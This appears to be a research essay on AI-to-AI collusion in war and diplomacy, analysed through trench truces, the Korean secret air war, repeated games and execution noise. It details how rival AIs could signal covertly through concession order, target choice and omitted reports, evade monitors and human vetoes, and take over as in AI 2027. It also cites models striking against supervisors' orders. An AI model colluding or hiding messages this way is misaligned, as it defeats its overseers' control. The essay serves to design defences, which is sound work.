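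The players were usually battalions of about a thousand men who faced each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. In Axelrod's analysis, a battalion always did better in the short run by shooting to kill, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous in the next big attack. But both battalions preferred a quiet sector to a deadly one. The payoffs therefore had the same order as in the power-line game, and the battalions faced each other long enough to reward restraint and punish attacks.

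The high commands had different payoffs from the soldiers. The Allies were fighting a war of attrition, in which equal losses would exhaust Germany first. From headquarters' point of view, a truce that spared both battalions was therefore a cartel that worked against Allied strategy.

### Truces in the trenches

In some of the early truces, soldiers shouted across to the enemy, or put up flags to mark places that snipers on both sides would leave alone. Headquarters easily suppressed these arrangements with orders, courts martial and punishments for whole battalions. But stopping the shouts and flags did not end the truces, because the two sides could also coordinate through their actions.

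For example, both armies brought up food after dark, which made mealtimes a natural focal point. The front went quiet at that hour, and the men carrying the rations grew careless enough to laugh and talk. Elsewhere, heavy rain stopped the fighting, which didn't resume when the weather cleared. A soldier writing about the summer of 1915 explained why nobody shelled the crowded supply road behind the German trenches: "if you prevent your enemy from drawing his rations, his remedy is simple". The supply roads had the same role as the power lines in the war between North and South.

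Artillery crews could signal peace by firing predictably. One British colonel worked out the German schedule within a day or two and knew to the minute where the next shell would fall. A German soldier described a British "evening gun" that fired at seven o'clock and always hit the same spot. A few men crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst.

If a gunner picked each day's firing time at random from the day's 1,440 minutes, the second day's shell would match the first's once in 1,440 times, so one repetition gives about 10.5 bits of evidence that the timing isn't random. North's AI needed roughly that many bits to show willingness. Real gunners also keep routines for reasons unrelated to a truce, so the enemy would need more than two evenings to be sure. Once the enemy understood the pattern, each punctual shell confirmed that the truce still held. Headquarters mistook the same regular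 firing for aggression.

The soldiers also made threats without words. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and gunners occasionally placed a few very accurate shots, to show that their restraint did not come from weakness. When one side broke the truce, the other often hit back two or three times as hard. A British officer wrote that his men rarely used rifle grenades because the Germans returned three for every one. These exchanges usually died down, since the side that had started them could choose not to respond and many of the shots missed.

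The truces survived troop rotations. A battalion left the front line about every eight days, and the departing men explained the local understandings to their replacements. An AI might need a similar handover, such as notes or a shared memory, to keep a bargain through software updates.

Some political scientists reject Axelrod's analysis of the trenches as a prisoner's dilemma. Joanne Gowa criticized it in a 1986 review, and an article published by Good Authority makes the same argument. The dispute affects how much we can learn about AIs from the truces. If soldiers gained nothing by killing the men opposite on a quiet day, restraint was the safer choice and needed little enforcement. An AI whose commanders reward every successful strike would have more reason to cheat.

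### How raids ended the truces

Headquarters could enforce any order whose results it could check. It could see whether the men had left their trenches in a big attack, but between attacks it could not tell who was shooting to kill and who was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent in a piece whenever headquarters wanted proof that the unit had patrolled no-man's-land.

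Raids made this kind of deception impossible. For each raid, headquarters ordered ten to two hundred men to enter the enemy's trenches and kill or capture the soldiers there. Raids produced prisoners if they succeeded and casualties if they failed. A battalion could not fake either result, nor could it arrange one with the enemy, since neither side would hand over its own men.

Raids removed the information each side had gained from predictable shelling. After a raid, the raiders could count on retaliation but could not predict when or where it would come. The unit they had attacked could not tell whether the raid was isolated or the first of many.

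Earlier exchanges had died down because the units involved let them. Now headquarters ordered the return raids as well and set their size, so the units could no longer hold back. The killing also made soldiers want revenge. Retaliation led to more retaliation, and the truces collapsed.

According to Axelrod, the British command began the raids to show the French that it was doing its share, not to end the truces. It also expected the raids to raise morale and kill more Germans than British. Whether they did either is still in dispute.

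North could use the same method without first proving that a cartel existed. It could order its AI to plan a strike on South's power lines, then send a drone to see whether the lights went out. But North would have to guess what the AIs were sparing. Raids worked because they attacked the safety that soldiers were trading. If North ordered strikes on the power lines, the two AIs could agree to spare something else.

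### A secret air war

During the Korean War, the American and Soviet governments both hid from their own people that Soviet pilots were flying MiG-15 jets against American aircraft. The Soviet Union was officially not fighting, and its pilots flew from bases across the Chinese border in Manchuria. American pilots first met MiG-15s in November 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*. In American Heritage, a veteran recalls that American linguists in Seoul listened to Soviet air force radio.

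By early 1952, American intelligence agencies had concluded that the UN forces and the Soviet Union were fighting a "de facto air war". They estimated that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of the political scientist Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*, gives these figures. The two-year air campaign became public only in the early 1990s, through Soviet archives and interviews with former pilots. According to Arbitter's book review in *Small Wars Journal* (2020), declassified American documents also show that officials in Washington knew about the campaign at the time and helped keep it secret.

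In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), Carson argues that Moscow and Washington both feared a wider war, and that secrecy between adversaries can keep a war limited. The two superpowers were already fighting each other, but neither public learned of it. Moscow could therefore help its allies and show resolve without openly challenging the United States. Washington could avoid public pressure to retaliate, which might have meant bombing the Manchurian airfields that were off limits to American bombers.

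Winter-Levy notes that Carson mostly uses "collusion" to mean tacit cooperation. Either government could have broken the understanding by making an announcement, and the other would have found out at once, so monitoring was very easy.

The case is weaker evidence that enemies can reach an understanding through moves alone, because nothing prevented the two governments from communicating. The secrecy may also have benefited the public it deceived, if it helped to prevent a third world war. Winter-Levy asks how to judge democratic leaders who mislead the public for that reason.

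Still, the Korean case suggests that two AIs could also cooperate by leaving things out of their reports. If North's AI noticed that South's AI was sparing certain targets, it could choose not to tell North. North would do well to have somebody else read the raw reports too. Winter-Levy points out that commercial satellites, smartphones and independent investigators have made covert operations harder to hide, and the same sources could help North notice what neither AI reports.

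### What a series of offers can say

A paraphraser has to leave an offer's terms unchanged, so it also preserves the size and order of the concessions in a series of offers, and these carry additional information.

Suppose North and South are discussing a ceasefire, and South will pay North a yearly fee to send gas through a pipeline on North's land. North would accept 40 million, South would pay up to 80 million, and neither knows the other's limit. North's AI first asks for 100 million, then makes concessions of 12, 6 and 3 million to reach 79 million. If each further concession is again half the previous one, the demand will never fall below 76 million. This suggests that North is close to its limit.

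If North's AI had instead conceded 3, 6 and then 12 million, its demand would also be 79 million, but the growing concessions would suggest that South could get more by waiting. Three concessions of different sizes can come in six orders, so the order alone can carry up to log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits without changing the first or last demand.

Ordinary negotiators also signal in this way, and North wants its AI to do it well. The danger is that the AIs may care about something that their ministers don't. Suppose the treaty must also say who will inspect the pipeline. Both governments would prefer human inspectors, but both AIs would like to do it themselves because it would give them more authority. They might exchange these offers:

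| Round | South's offer (millions) | Inspectors in South's draft | North's reply (millions) | North's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Human | 100 | – |
| 2 | 33 | AI | 88 | 12 |
| 3 | 36 | Human | 85 | 3 |
| 4 | 39 | AI | 73 | 12 |

North's AI never mentions the inspectors, but it concedes 12 million when South's draft includes a clause that has the AIs do the inspections, and only 3 million when the draft leaves that clause out. South's AI can infer what North's AI wants, and the larger concession gives South's ministers a reason to accept the clause. North loses money, and both governments lose inspectors who don't depend on the AIs.

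Three concessions are not enough for South's AI to be sure. If North's AI had made two large concessions and one small one in random order, the order would match the clause by chance one time in three. A longer negotiation would make the pattern clearer to South's AI and to any official who put the offers in a table. But the official might still see nothing wrong, since honest negotiators often trade money for a clause they want.

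### How language models bargain

Experiments suggest that language models already reveal information through their offers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models negotiated supply contracts in which buyers had private information. When buyers made the first offer, the terms they asked for varied with their private information and so revealed it.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested bargaining in which buyers and sellers exchanged only prices, and any price between $225,000 and $235,000 was acceptable to both. All the models opened at the bottom of this range as buyers, and two revealed their limits early as sellers. People opened closer to the middle and reliably settled at about $230,000. People were therefore better at coordinating through numbers alone, although the models were fairly small.

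Concessions can also mislead. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) describes a negotiation in which Claude Opus 4.6 played a seller who would have accepted 49.6, facing a buyer who would have paid 82.6. Claude asked for 88, then 83 and eventually 79, presenting its price cuts as real concessions. These small cuts suggested that its limit was far above 49.6. The buyer accepted 79, which gave Claude about 89% of the available gain. A cartel member would have to consider that its partner might be bluffing in the same way.

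Other models send signals that are hard to read. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that smaller models, especially GPT-4o-mini, sometimes made an offer as the buyer and then followed it with lower ones. People rarely do this, since offers normally move towards a settlement.

Models seem to find it easier to understand what the other side wants than to use that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some models what their negotiating partner valued. The models represented these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. The better-informed side often made concessions and got little in return. Requiring models to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual offers look more strategic, but did not make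 the final agreements more efficient.

An AI can also harm its own side without joining a cartel. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental for them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers have mostly built and tested agents to help the person they are talking to. A negotiating agent has to protect its user from the person it is talking to, while still carrying out the user's reasonable requests.

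*Loyal Agents* proposes training agents against a fixed model and basing part of the reward on what that model can infer. In principle, this could discourage leaks through an offer's terms as well as its wording. But a negotiator must reveal something to reach a deal, so training cannot remove every signal.

### Models in simulated crises

In simulated wars, language models have been much more ready to fight than to collude. In Payne's experiment with rival nuclear states, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes.

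The models were also unreliable partners. Each turn, they announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels they were more aggressive than announced 60% to 70% of the time. Its opponents didn't adapt, even though they could remember its earlier behaviour. A cartel between such models would be fragile, because one of them could build trust and then exploit it.

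Payne also had each model play against a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, the only game in which neither side used a nuclear weapon.

That game looks a little like the truces in the trenches, but one of the two states slowly lost territory throughout. GPT-5.2 was also restrained against other models when there was no deadline, and it lost all four of those games. Its restraint therefore looks more like a general habit than a bargain with its copy. GPT-5.2 was much less restrained in games with a deadline, where its median peak on the escalation scale was 900, compared with 175 in open-ended games. On that scale, 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war.

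Time limits had a similar effect in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each period, the models chose whether to attack, and the game ended as soon as one did. The researcher ran 80 games under each condition.

| Conditions | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown end, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown end, no messages | 81.3% |
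| Two players, known end, no messages | 100% |

Game theory predicts that enemies who both know when their conflict will end won't cooperate at all. In the final period, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both attack. Each expects this, so both also attack in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. Wars rarely have a known final day, so this reasoning usually wouldn't prevent two AIs at war from cooperating.

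The 65% figure also means that in 28 of the 80 games, two models stayed at peace for all ten periods without exchanging a message. This is evidence that models can sometimes restrain themselves tacitly. But the game's rules made peace good for both players, so neither model was betraying its side.

The high rates of escalation may partly reflect how researchers design these games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and repeatedly avoided war, even after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the designers told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. Their players described their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so League and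 Dawson cannot say which difference mattered.

Models are less extreme when they answer a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise states in 76 escalation scenarios. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. This inconsistency would make a tacit bargain harder even between two copies of one model, because neither could reliably predict what the other would do.

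In an experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, as summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). On the evidence so far, North should worry at least as much about an AI that starts a wider war as about one that secretly holds back. But readiness to escalate does not rule out a cartel, because two AIs might both gain from an arms race.

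### The deal in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, imagines such an arms race. In its darker ending, an American company's AI, Agent-5, is far more capable than any human by 2028. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, is only slightly superhuman. DeepCent-2 recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in the same position, and the two become allies.

Once each AI has alarmed its own military, both countries set up special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of factories and robots. In 2029, the AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them. The governments believe it will serve both countries, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs, and in 2030 it kills most of humanity with biological weapons.

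The shared successor is meant to solve the problem of trust. Each country replaces its old AI gradually, while both sides check that the other is doing the same. If one AI breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own country's infrastructure that already runs the new system. The scenario describes the technology for this as impossible today.

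The story depends on several other assumptions. Both AIs must have developed goals that their makers did not intend, and must have hidden them successfully. Both governments must trust the AIs enough to give them control of weapons and factories. Human oversight must also fail, which it does in the American case partly because Agent-5 designed much of the system meant to watch it. Agent-5 must prefer a compromise to a fight, even though its large initial lead means it might win. The writers compare predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and say they are not particularly attached to this version of events.

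Paraphrasing and air-gapping would make the final deal much harder, because the two AIs could not easily design a successor together without exchanging detailed plans. These measures would do less to prevent the arms race, because it does not require the AIs to exchange messages. If North's AI exaggerates the threat from South, North builds more weapons, which makes the warnings of South's AI true. Each AI gains authority as its own side arms.

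## Randomizing the moves that are carried out

An AI proposes moves and its side carries them out, so North can add randomness between the two steps. Randomness added deliberately at this point is called execution noise. North could add it in two ways. In a draw, the AI lists several near-equal moves and a trusted device picks one at random. In replacement, the AI chooses a single move and the device sometimes substitutes another. A draw disrupts the AI's signals and does little harm to North's position. Replacement also makes it harder for the two AIs to check on each other, but North has to fight with worse moves.

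### Drawing from a list

Suppose North's AI judges eight bridges equally worth striking tonight. If it chose the target itself, it could use that choice to send South's AI three bits. Instead, it submits all eight bridges and the device picks one at random. South's AI still sees which bridge was struck, but the choice carries no message from North's AI because the device made it.

Randomizing is the nearest equivalent of paraphrasing for moves. Just as a paraphraser picks one of several wordings with the same meaning, the device picks one of several moves with the same value to North. A program that swapped one bridge for another on its own would need military judgement. In a draw, the AI supplies that judgement when it lists the moves, so the device can be as simple as a pair of dice. The weakness is that North doesn't trust the AI that writes the list.

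The AI can still signal through its choice of list. Suppose four of the bridges cross a northern river and four cross a southern one. If the AI lists only the northern four, a northern bridge falls whichever one the device picks, and South's AI receives one bit. If there are *n* near-equal moves and every list must contain at least *m* of them, the AI can send at most

log₂ *n* − log₂ *m* = log₂ (*n*/*m*) bits per move.

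The move South's AI sees can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, and at least log₂ *m* of those are random, which leaves at most log₂(*n*/*m*) bits for a message. With eight possible bridges (*n* = 8), lists of two (*m* = 2) leave up to 2 bits, and lists of four leave up to 1. The channel closes only if every list contains all eight bridges, and North cannot easily tell whether a list is complete.

North also depends on the AI to report which moves are equally good. An AI that wants to spare South's power lines can leave attacks on them off every list, so the draw will never select one. The draw would scramble the AI's messages but wouldn't prevent a bargain to spare the lines. The AI could also claim that only one move is good and submit a list of one. North could forbid short lists, but some positions have only one good move, and the rule would then make North risk playing a bad one.

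A weaker, trusted system could check the lists for gaps, but like a weak paraphraser, it would sometimes fail to understand what it was checking. It might work better to ask several dissimilar AIs for lists and draw from the combined list. One AI could then no longer protect a target by leaving it out, although it could still add bad targets.

The device must also choose at random, in a way the AI cannot predict. If the AI knew that the device would pick the third item, it could put its signal there. Officers must also be willing to order every strike on the list, since the device may pick any of them.

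### Replacing the chosen move

Replacement can affect choices that the AI would keep off its lists. For example, when the AI makes its daily choice between striking South's power lines and sparing them, the device does the opposite with probability *e*. If South's AI can see the result clearly, the choice has a capacity of 1 − *H*(*e*) bits. The table also shows how much information 42 such choices could carry, one for each day of the six-week war over the valleys, and how many times the AI would have to repeat one bit for South's AI to read it correctly 95% of the time.

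| Chance of a flip, *e* | Capacity (bits per move) | Limit for 42 moves (bits) | Repetitions for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.40 | 0.03 | 1.2 | about 65 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.3 | about 270 |

The simplest way to repeat a bit is to send it an odd number of times and let the receiver take the majority. With three repetitions and *e* = 0.1, the receiver gets the bit wrong only if the device flips at least two of the three, which happens with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or 2.8%.

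Choosing one of eight ways to divide the valleys takes three bits. At *e* = 0.25, North's AI could send each bit nine times, using 27 of its 42 moves, and all three would arrive correctly about 86% of the time. At *e* = 0.4, it would need about 195 moves for the same reliability, far more than the 42 it has. But an army that launches 50 strikes a day would give its AI that many moves in four days. As Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion implies, a low capacity is reassuring only if the AI also has few moves.

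Replacement is much less effective when the AI has more options. Suppose the AI chooses among eight nearly equal targets, and the device replaces its choice with one of the other seven 45% of the time. The chosen target comes up 55% of the time and each of the others only about 6%, so a strike can carry 0.74 bits, roughly a hundred times as much as in the two-way case. To close the channel, the device would have to replace the choice seven times in eight, which is the same as picking from all eight at random.

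The replacements must also come from officers or from another system. If North's AI supplied them, the power lines would be missing again.

### Catching a cheat through noise

Replacing moves also makes it harder for each AI to check whether the other is keeping their bargain. If South's power lines go down, South's AI cannot tell whether North's AI broke the bargain or the device substituted the move.

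Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit on the temptation that any bargain can withstand when players see each other's moves imperfectly:

gain from deviating ≤ √[ *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × detectability × payoff variance ].

Here *δ* is the players' patience, which in this case is the chance that the war lasts another day. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes what the players can observe. Payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff varies over the game, including any days of punishment. Each term is an average over the whole game, with later days counting for less.

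The limit exists because a threat deters cheating only if cheating changes what the rival sees, and what the rival sees changes the cheat's future payoffs. When cheating is hard to detect, those payoffs must change a lot in response to weak evidence, and they must change soon, because distant punishments matter little to the cheat.

To calculate detectability, take each thing the rival might see, find the fraction by which a deviation would change its probability, square that fraction and average the results. If North's AI spares the power lines, South's AI sees a quiet day with probability 1 − *e* and a strike with probability *e*. If North's AI deviates, the two probabilities trade places. Detectability is therefore

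(1 − 2*e*)²/(1 − *e*) + (1 − 2*e*)²/*e* = (1 − 2*e*)² / [*e*(1 − *e*)].

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the limit to a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 point each, two defectors earn nothing, and a lone defector earns 2 while the other player loses 1. If *c* is the share of days on which both cooperate, the limit implies

*c* ≤ 2.5 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × detectability × (1 − *c*).

Solving this for *c* gives a ceiling on cooperation. (A July 2023 draft by Sugaya and Wolitzky goes on to a simpler formula with lower ceilings, but that formula doesn't follow from this inequality.)

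| Chance of a flip, *e* | Detectability | Ceiling at *δ* = 0.9 | Ceiling at *δ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 79% | 98% |
| 0.45 | 0.04 | 48% | 91% |

A war with *δ* = 0.9 lasts ten days on average, and one with *δ* = 0.99 lasts a hundred. Flipping 45% of moves limits cooperation to about half of the days in the short war, but still allows it on nine days out of ten in the long one. The factor *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is the expected number of later days, so if noise cuts detectability to a tenth, making that number ten times larger restores the original limit on cooperation.

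The example assumes that players see each other's moves through noise, but that the moves themselves don't change. Replacement changes the moves, which also shrinks the gain from cheating and the payoff variance. Suppose both sides flip a quarter of moves in the original power-line game. An AI that plans to strike while the other plans to spare now expects to gain 0.875 points, compared with 2 points without noise. But keeping the bargain is also worth less, because it now yields 1 point a day more than open conflict instead of 2. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's game, the two effects cancel out. Flips multiply every difference in expected payoffs by 1 − 2*e*, so both sides of the inequality shrink in the same proportion and the ceilings don't change.

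The limit rules some bargains out, but a bargain that satisfies it may still fail. Sugaya and Wolitzky analyze a version of the game in which players move very often and each move reveals very little. To earn 90% of the full cooperative payoff, the players need detectability to be at least about twice 1 − *δ*, but the proof that they can earn that much requires it to be about 340 times 1 − *δ*. Most combinations in the table have ratios between those two figures.

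The limit holds even if the cartel has a neutral mediator that collects everything the players' signals reveal and tells each player what to do, which two AIs without a link would not have. The limit also applies to each player separately, so North can benefit from randomizing its own moves even if South does nothing. North's AI could then cheat on the cartel while the randomization hid it, and South's AI would have reason to expect this.

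### Price wars without a culprit

Noise can make a cartel punish its members when nobody has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) gives the standard model of this problem. Several firms agree to hold back output, but each can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak.

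In their solution, the firms keep output low as long as the price stays above a threshold. If it drops below, they all raise output for a fixed number of periods, then lower it again. They may all know that weak demand probably caused the drop, but they have to raise output anyway, because if they excused low prices, any firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

Two AIs that followed this rule would spare the power lines until an unexplained strike, fight for perhaps a week, and then resume their bargain. The device's flips would make these fights more common. North would benefit during each fight, because its AI would propose the strikes it had been withholding, but the cartel would survive.

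Economists have tested the model on the Joint Executive Committee, a railroad cartel of the 1880s. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reports that Ellison found in 1994 that the railroads came close to the monopoly outcome, and that he identified several factors that set off price wars. But the estimated punishments were too weak to deter cheating, and there was evidence of secret price cuts, which the model does not predict.

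Real players may also be less willing to make peace again. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory study of Green and Porter's theory and a rival one, found that monitoring was a key factor in collusion, but that permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones. If two AIs behaved that way, a single flip could end their bargain, so even rare flips would be a strong defence.

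### How people and programs cope with noise

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, is the closest test of replacement, and it found more patience than that. In the experiment, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer changed intended moves to their opposites with a known probability. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only the move the other player ended up making, not the one they had intended.

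The researchers tried three error rates in the version of the game that rewarded cooperation most. They also measured leniency, which is how often players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness, which is how often players who had started defecting went back to cooperating.

| Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
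| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Flipping one move in 16 did not visibly reduce cooperation, since the difference between 78% and 82% could be chance. Flipping one in eight reduced it by about a quarter. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. When moves were sometimes flipped, the most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections in a row before punishing. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

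Cheats can exploit leniency. Some of Fudenberg's players said they cooperated at first and then defected, hoping their partners would blame the computer. Others defected at the start and switched to cooperation later.

Noise did more damage when cooperation was less rewarding. Without errors, players in the least rewarding version could have sustained cooperation, because the threat of permanent defection works once the chance of another round reaches two-thirds. With an error rate of 1/8, constant defection was the only equilibrium, though players still cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 49% to 61% in the more rewarding versions. Noise therefore breaks up a cartel more easily when its members gain little from cooperating.

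Aoyagi and Fréchette tested a much wider range of noise. After each round, pairs of students saw a number instead of each other's moves. The number averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, but a random error shifted it up or down. The game continued after each round with probability 0.9. In the results below, 0 is the payoff from constant defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The theoretical maximum is the most that two players can earn by following the same plan, based only on the numbers they both see.

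| Typical size of the error (standard deviation) | Theoretical maximum | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No number shown | 0 | 0.27 |

Cooperation fell steadily as the noise increased, but at high noise it stayed well above the theoretical maximum. Some of the excess may be ordinary goodwill, since players who met a new partner every round still scored 0.42. With experience, players cooperated more when the noise was low and less when it was high. Two AIs might not show the same goodwill, judging by the models in Payne's nuclear crises.

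People adapt to noise in other ways too. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared perfect monitoring with noisy signals seen either by both players or privately by each. Players sustained cooperation in all three settings, and they used more complex and more lenient strategies when signals were noisy.

If North already randomizes its moves, it may do little more to weaken a cartel by also delaying the reports its AI receives so that the AI reacts more slowly. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long players in a market with noisy prices had to wait before they could change their output. Quick reactions normally help collusion because a cheat has less time to profit. Under noise they can also hurt it, because players punish on too little evidence. In the experiment,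 the benefit of quick reactions disappeared.

Programs can learn to collude despite noise as well, if they have enough time. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested two Q-learning programs in a version of Green and Porter's market. When the programs could see each other's output and demand was steady, they gained 84% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When they could see only the price, they gained 76% with random changes in demand of about ±3%, and 72% with changes of up to ±17%. After allowing for the effect of uncertain demand itself, the researchers estimated that imperfect monitoring reduced the gain by 9 percentage points with the smaller changes and 17 with the larger ones.

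As in the researchers' earlier experiment with visible prices, the programs responded to a deviation with a temporary price war. Each program stored only the last price, so it could not count how many periods a punishment had lasted. Instead, the programs punished lower prices more harshly, and the war faded as the price recovered.

Like other Q-learners, these programs needed far more practice than they would get in a war. The noise also didn't always hide the rival's move, since a very high or very low price still revealed it. Even so, the result suggests that North shouldn't count on natural uncertainty, such as weather and missed shots, to break up a cartel.

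### Why messages must stay blocked

Execution noise is much less effective if South's AI can find out what North's AI intended. Rand and Fudenberg led an experiment in which a computer again changed some moves, but players could see both the intended move and the actual one. Cooperation returned to about the level of games without noise, and most players responded only to intentions. North therefore has to both randomize its AI's moves and keep the AI's original proposals secret.

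A message could undo the noise in the same way. After an unexpected strike, North's AI might slip a hint into the next ceasefire draft that the device was responsible. Any cheat could make the same excuse, but Awaya and Krishna proved that even unverifiable messages can help a great deal. Without messages, players with noisy private views can only reach payoffs close to what they could get in a single round. How close depends on their patience and the quality of monitoring. In some of these games, messages let them nearly reach full cooperation.

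The reason is that two poor observations can be informative together. Suppose both AIs track the fighting around the valleys, and their readings usually rise and fall together while both keep the bargain. If one cheats, the readings drift apart. Neither AI can detect this from its own readings alone, but they can if they exchange reports. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that their own limit depends on all the signals together, while Awaya and Krishna's limit on play without messages depends only on what the other players' own signals reveal.

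Random replacement and the two older defences therefore work better together. Replacement makes each AI's own observations less reliable, while paraphrasing and the air gap make it harder for the AIs to share those observations. The AIs could try to share them through their moves, but replacement slows that channel too. They might still manage to apologize through their moves. If the device had ordered a strike on South's power lines, North's AI could accept South's retaliation without proposing another strike, and South's AI might correctly conclude that the first strike was a mistake.

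The errors on the two sides must also be independent. Suppose North and South bought devices that ordered strikes on the power lines on the same random days. If both sides' lines went down together, the AIs could blame the devices, but if only one side's lines did, they would know somebody had cheated. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed an experiment around this kind of loophole, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players see noisy signals of each other's moves. In one version, the signals are correlated in a way that can support full cooperation.

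### The price of worse moves

If the draw is honest, North loses very little by choosing at random among near-equal moves. Kim and colleagues' chess programs hid a mark in their moves with no measurable loss of strength, and the loss here should be about as small. Randomizing may even help North, since South's troops can't prepare for a strike that North's own AI could not predict.

Replacement weakens North's play more because it is useful mainly when the moves are not equally good. On average, North loses *e* times the difference in value between the AI's choice and its replacement. In the chess position where the best move scored +2.96 pawns and the next best −4.11, playing the second move one time in ten would lose 0.7 pawns on average. At *e* = 0.45, the average loss would be 3.2 pawns, roughly the value of a knight.

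North could exempt decisive moves from replacement, but someone has to identify them. If the AI does, it can call a move decisive whenever it wants its signal to get through. If officers do, they have to recognise decisive moves without the AI's help, and North uses the AI partly because they often can't.

The heaviest noise also defeats the purpose of having an AI. Flipping a two-way choice 45% of the time has the same effect as tossing a coin for nine moves in ten and following the AI on the rest. This much noise lowers the ceiling to about half in a ten-day war, but still allows a cartel in a hundred-day war. Lighter noise harms North less, but Fudenberg's players cooperated as much when one move in 16 was flipped as when none were.

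North would therefore do better to replace moves only for a few choices that a cartel might care about and where a mistake would do little harm. One example is whether to strike the power lines this week, since an unnecessary strike would waste some ammunition. A random order to withdraw could lose a valley.

An airline can add a random amount of up to a dollar to every fare at little cost, but like rounding, this removes only messages in the last digits. In a negotiation between North and South, replacing North's offer with a random one is dangerous because South may accept it before North can withdraw it. North can still choose an offer at random, but only from packages its ministers would be content to sign.

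## A human veto over proposed moves

North's officers can already refuse any strike that the AI proposes. This veto hurts North less than random replacement, because officers refuse only moves that look wrong and the army never has to carry out a move picked by chance. But it has two weaknesses as a defence against a cartel. The AI can still signal by choosing among nearly equal moves, because they all look acceptable, and the veto cannot correct for moves that the AI never proposes.

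### The veto as a filter

Suppose North's AI picks each target from *k* near-equal ones, and a reviewer who does not know the code rejects a share *v* of its proposals at random. The rejected proposals tell South's AI nothing, but the others carry as much as before. The channel therefore falls from log₂ *k* bits to about

(1 − *v*) log₂ *k* bits per proposal.

If North's AI chooses among eight targets and a human rejects a quarter of its proposals, it can send South's AI an average of 2.25 bits per proposal instead of 3. The loss is small because North's AI knows which proposals were rejected. It can repeat each one until it is approved, and South's AI can read the message from the strikes that land, in order, as it would without the veto.

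Officers do better if they replace a rejected strike with one of their own, because South's AI then can't tell which strikes to ignore. The table assumes they pick the replacement at random from the same eight targets.

| Share of proposals rejected | Bits left if no strike follows | Bits left if officers substitute a target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
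| 90% | 0.3 | 0.04 |

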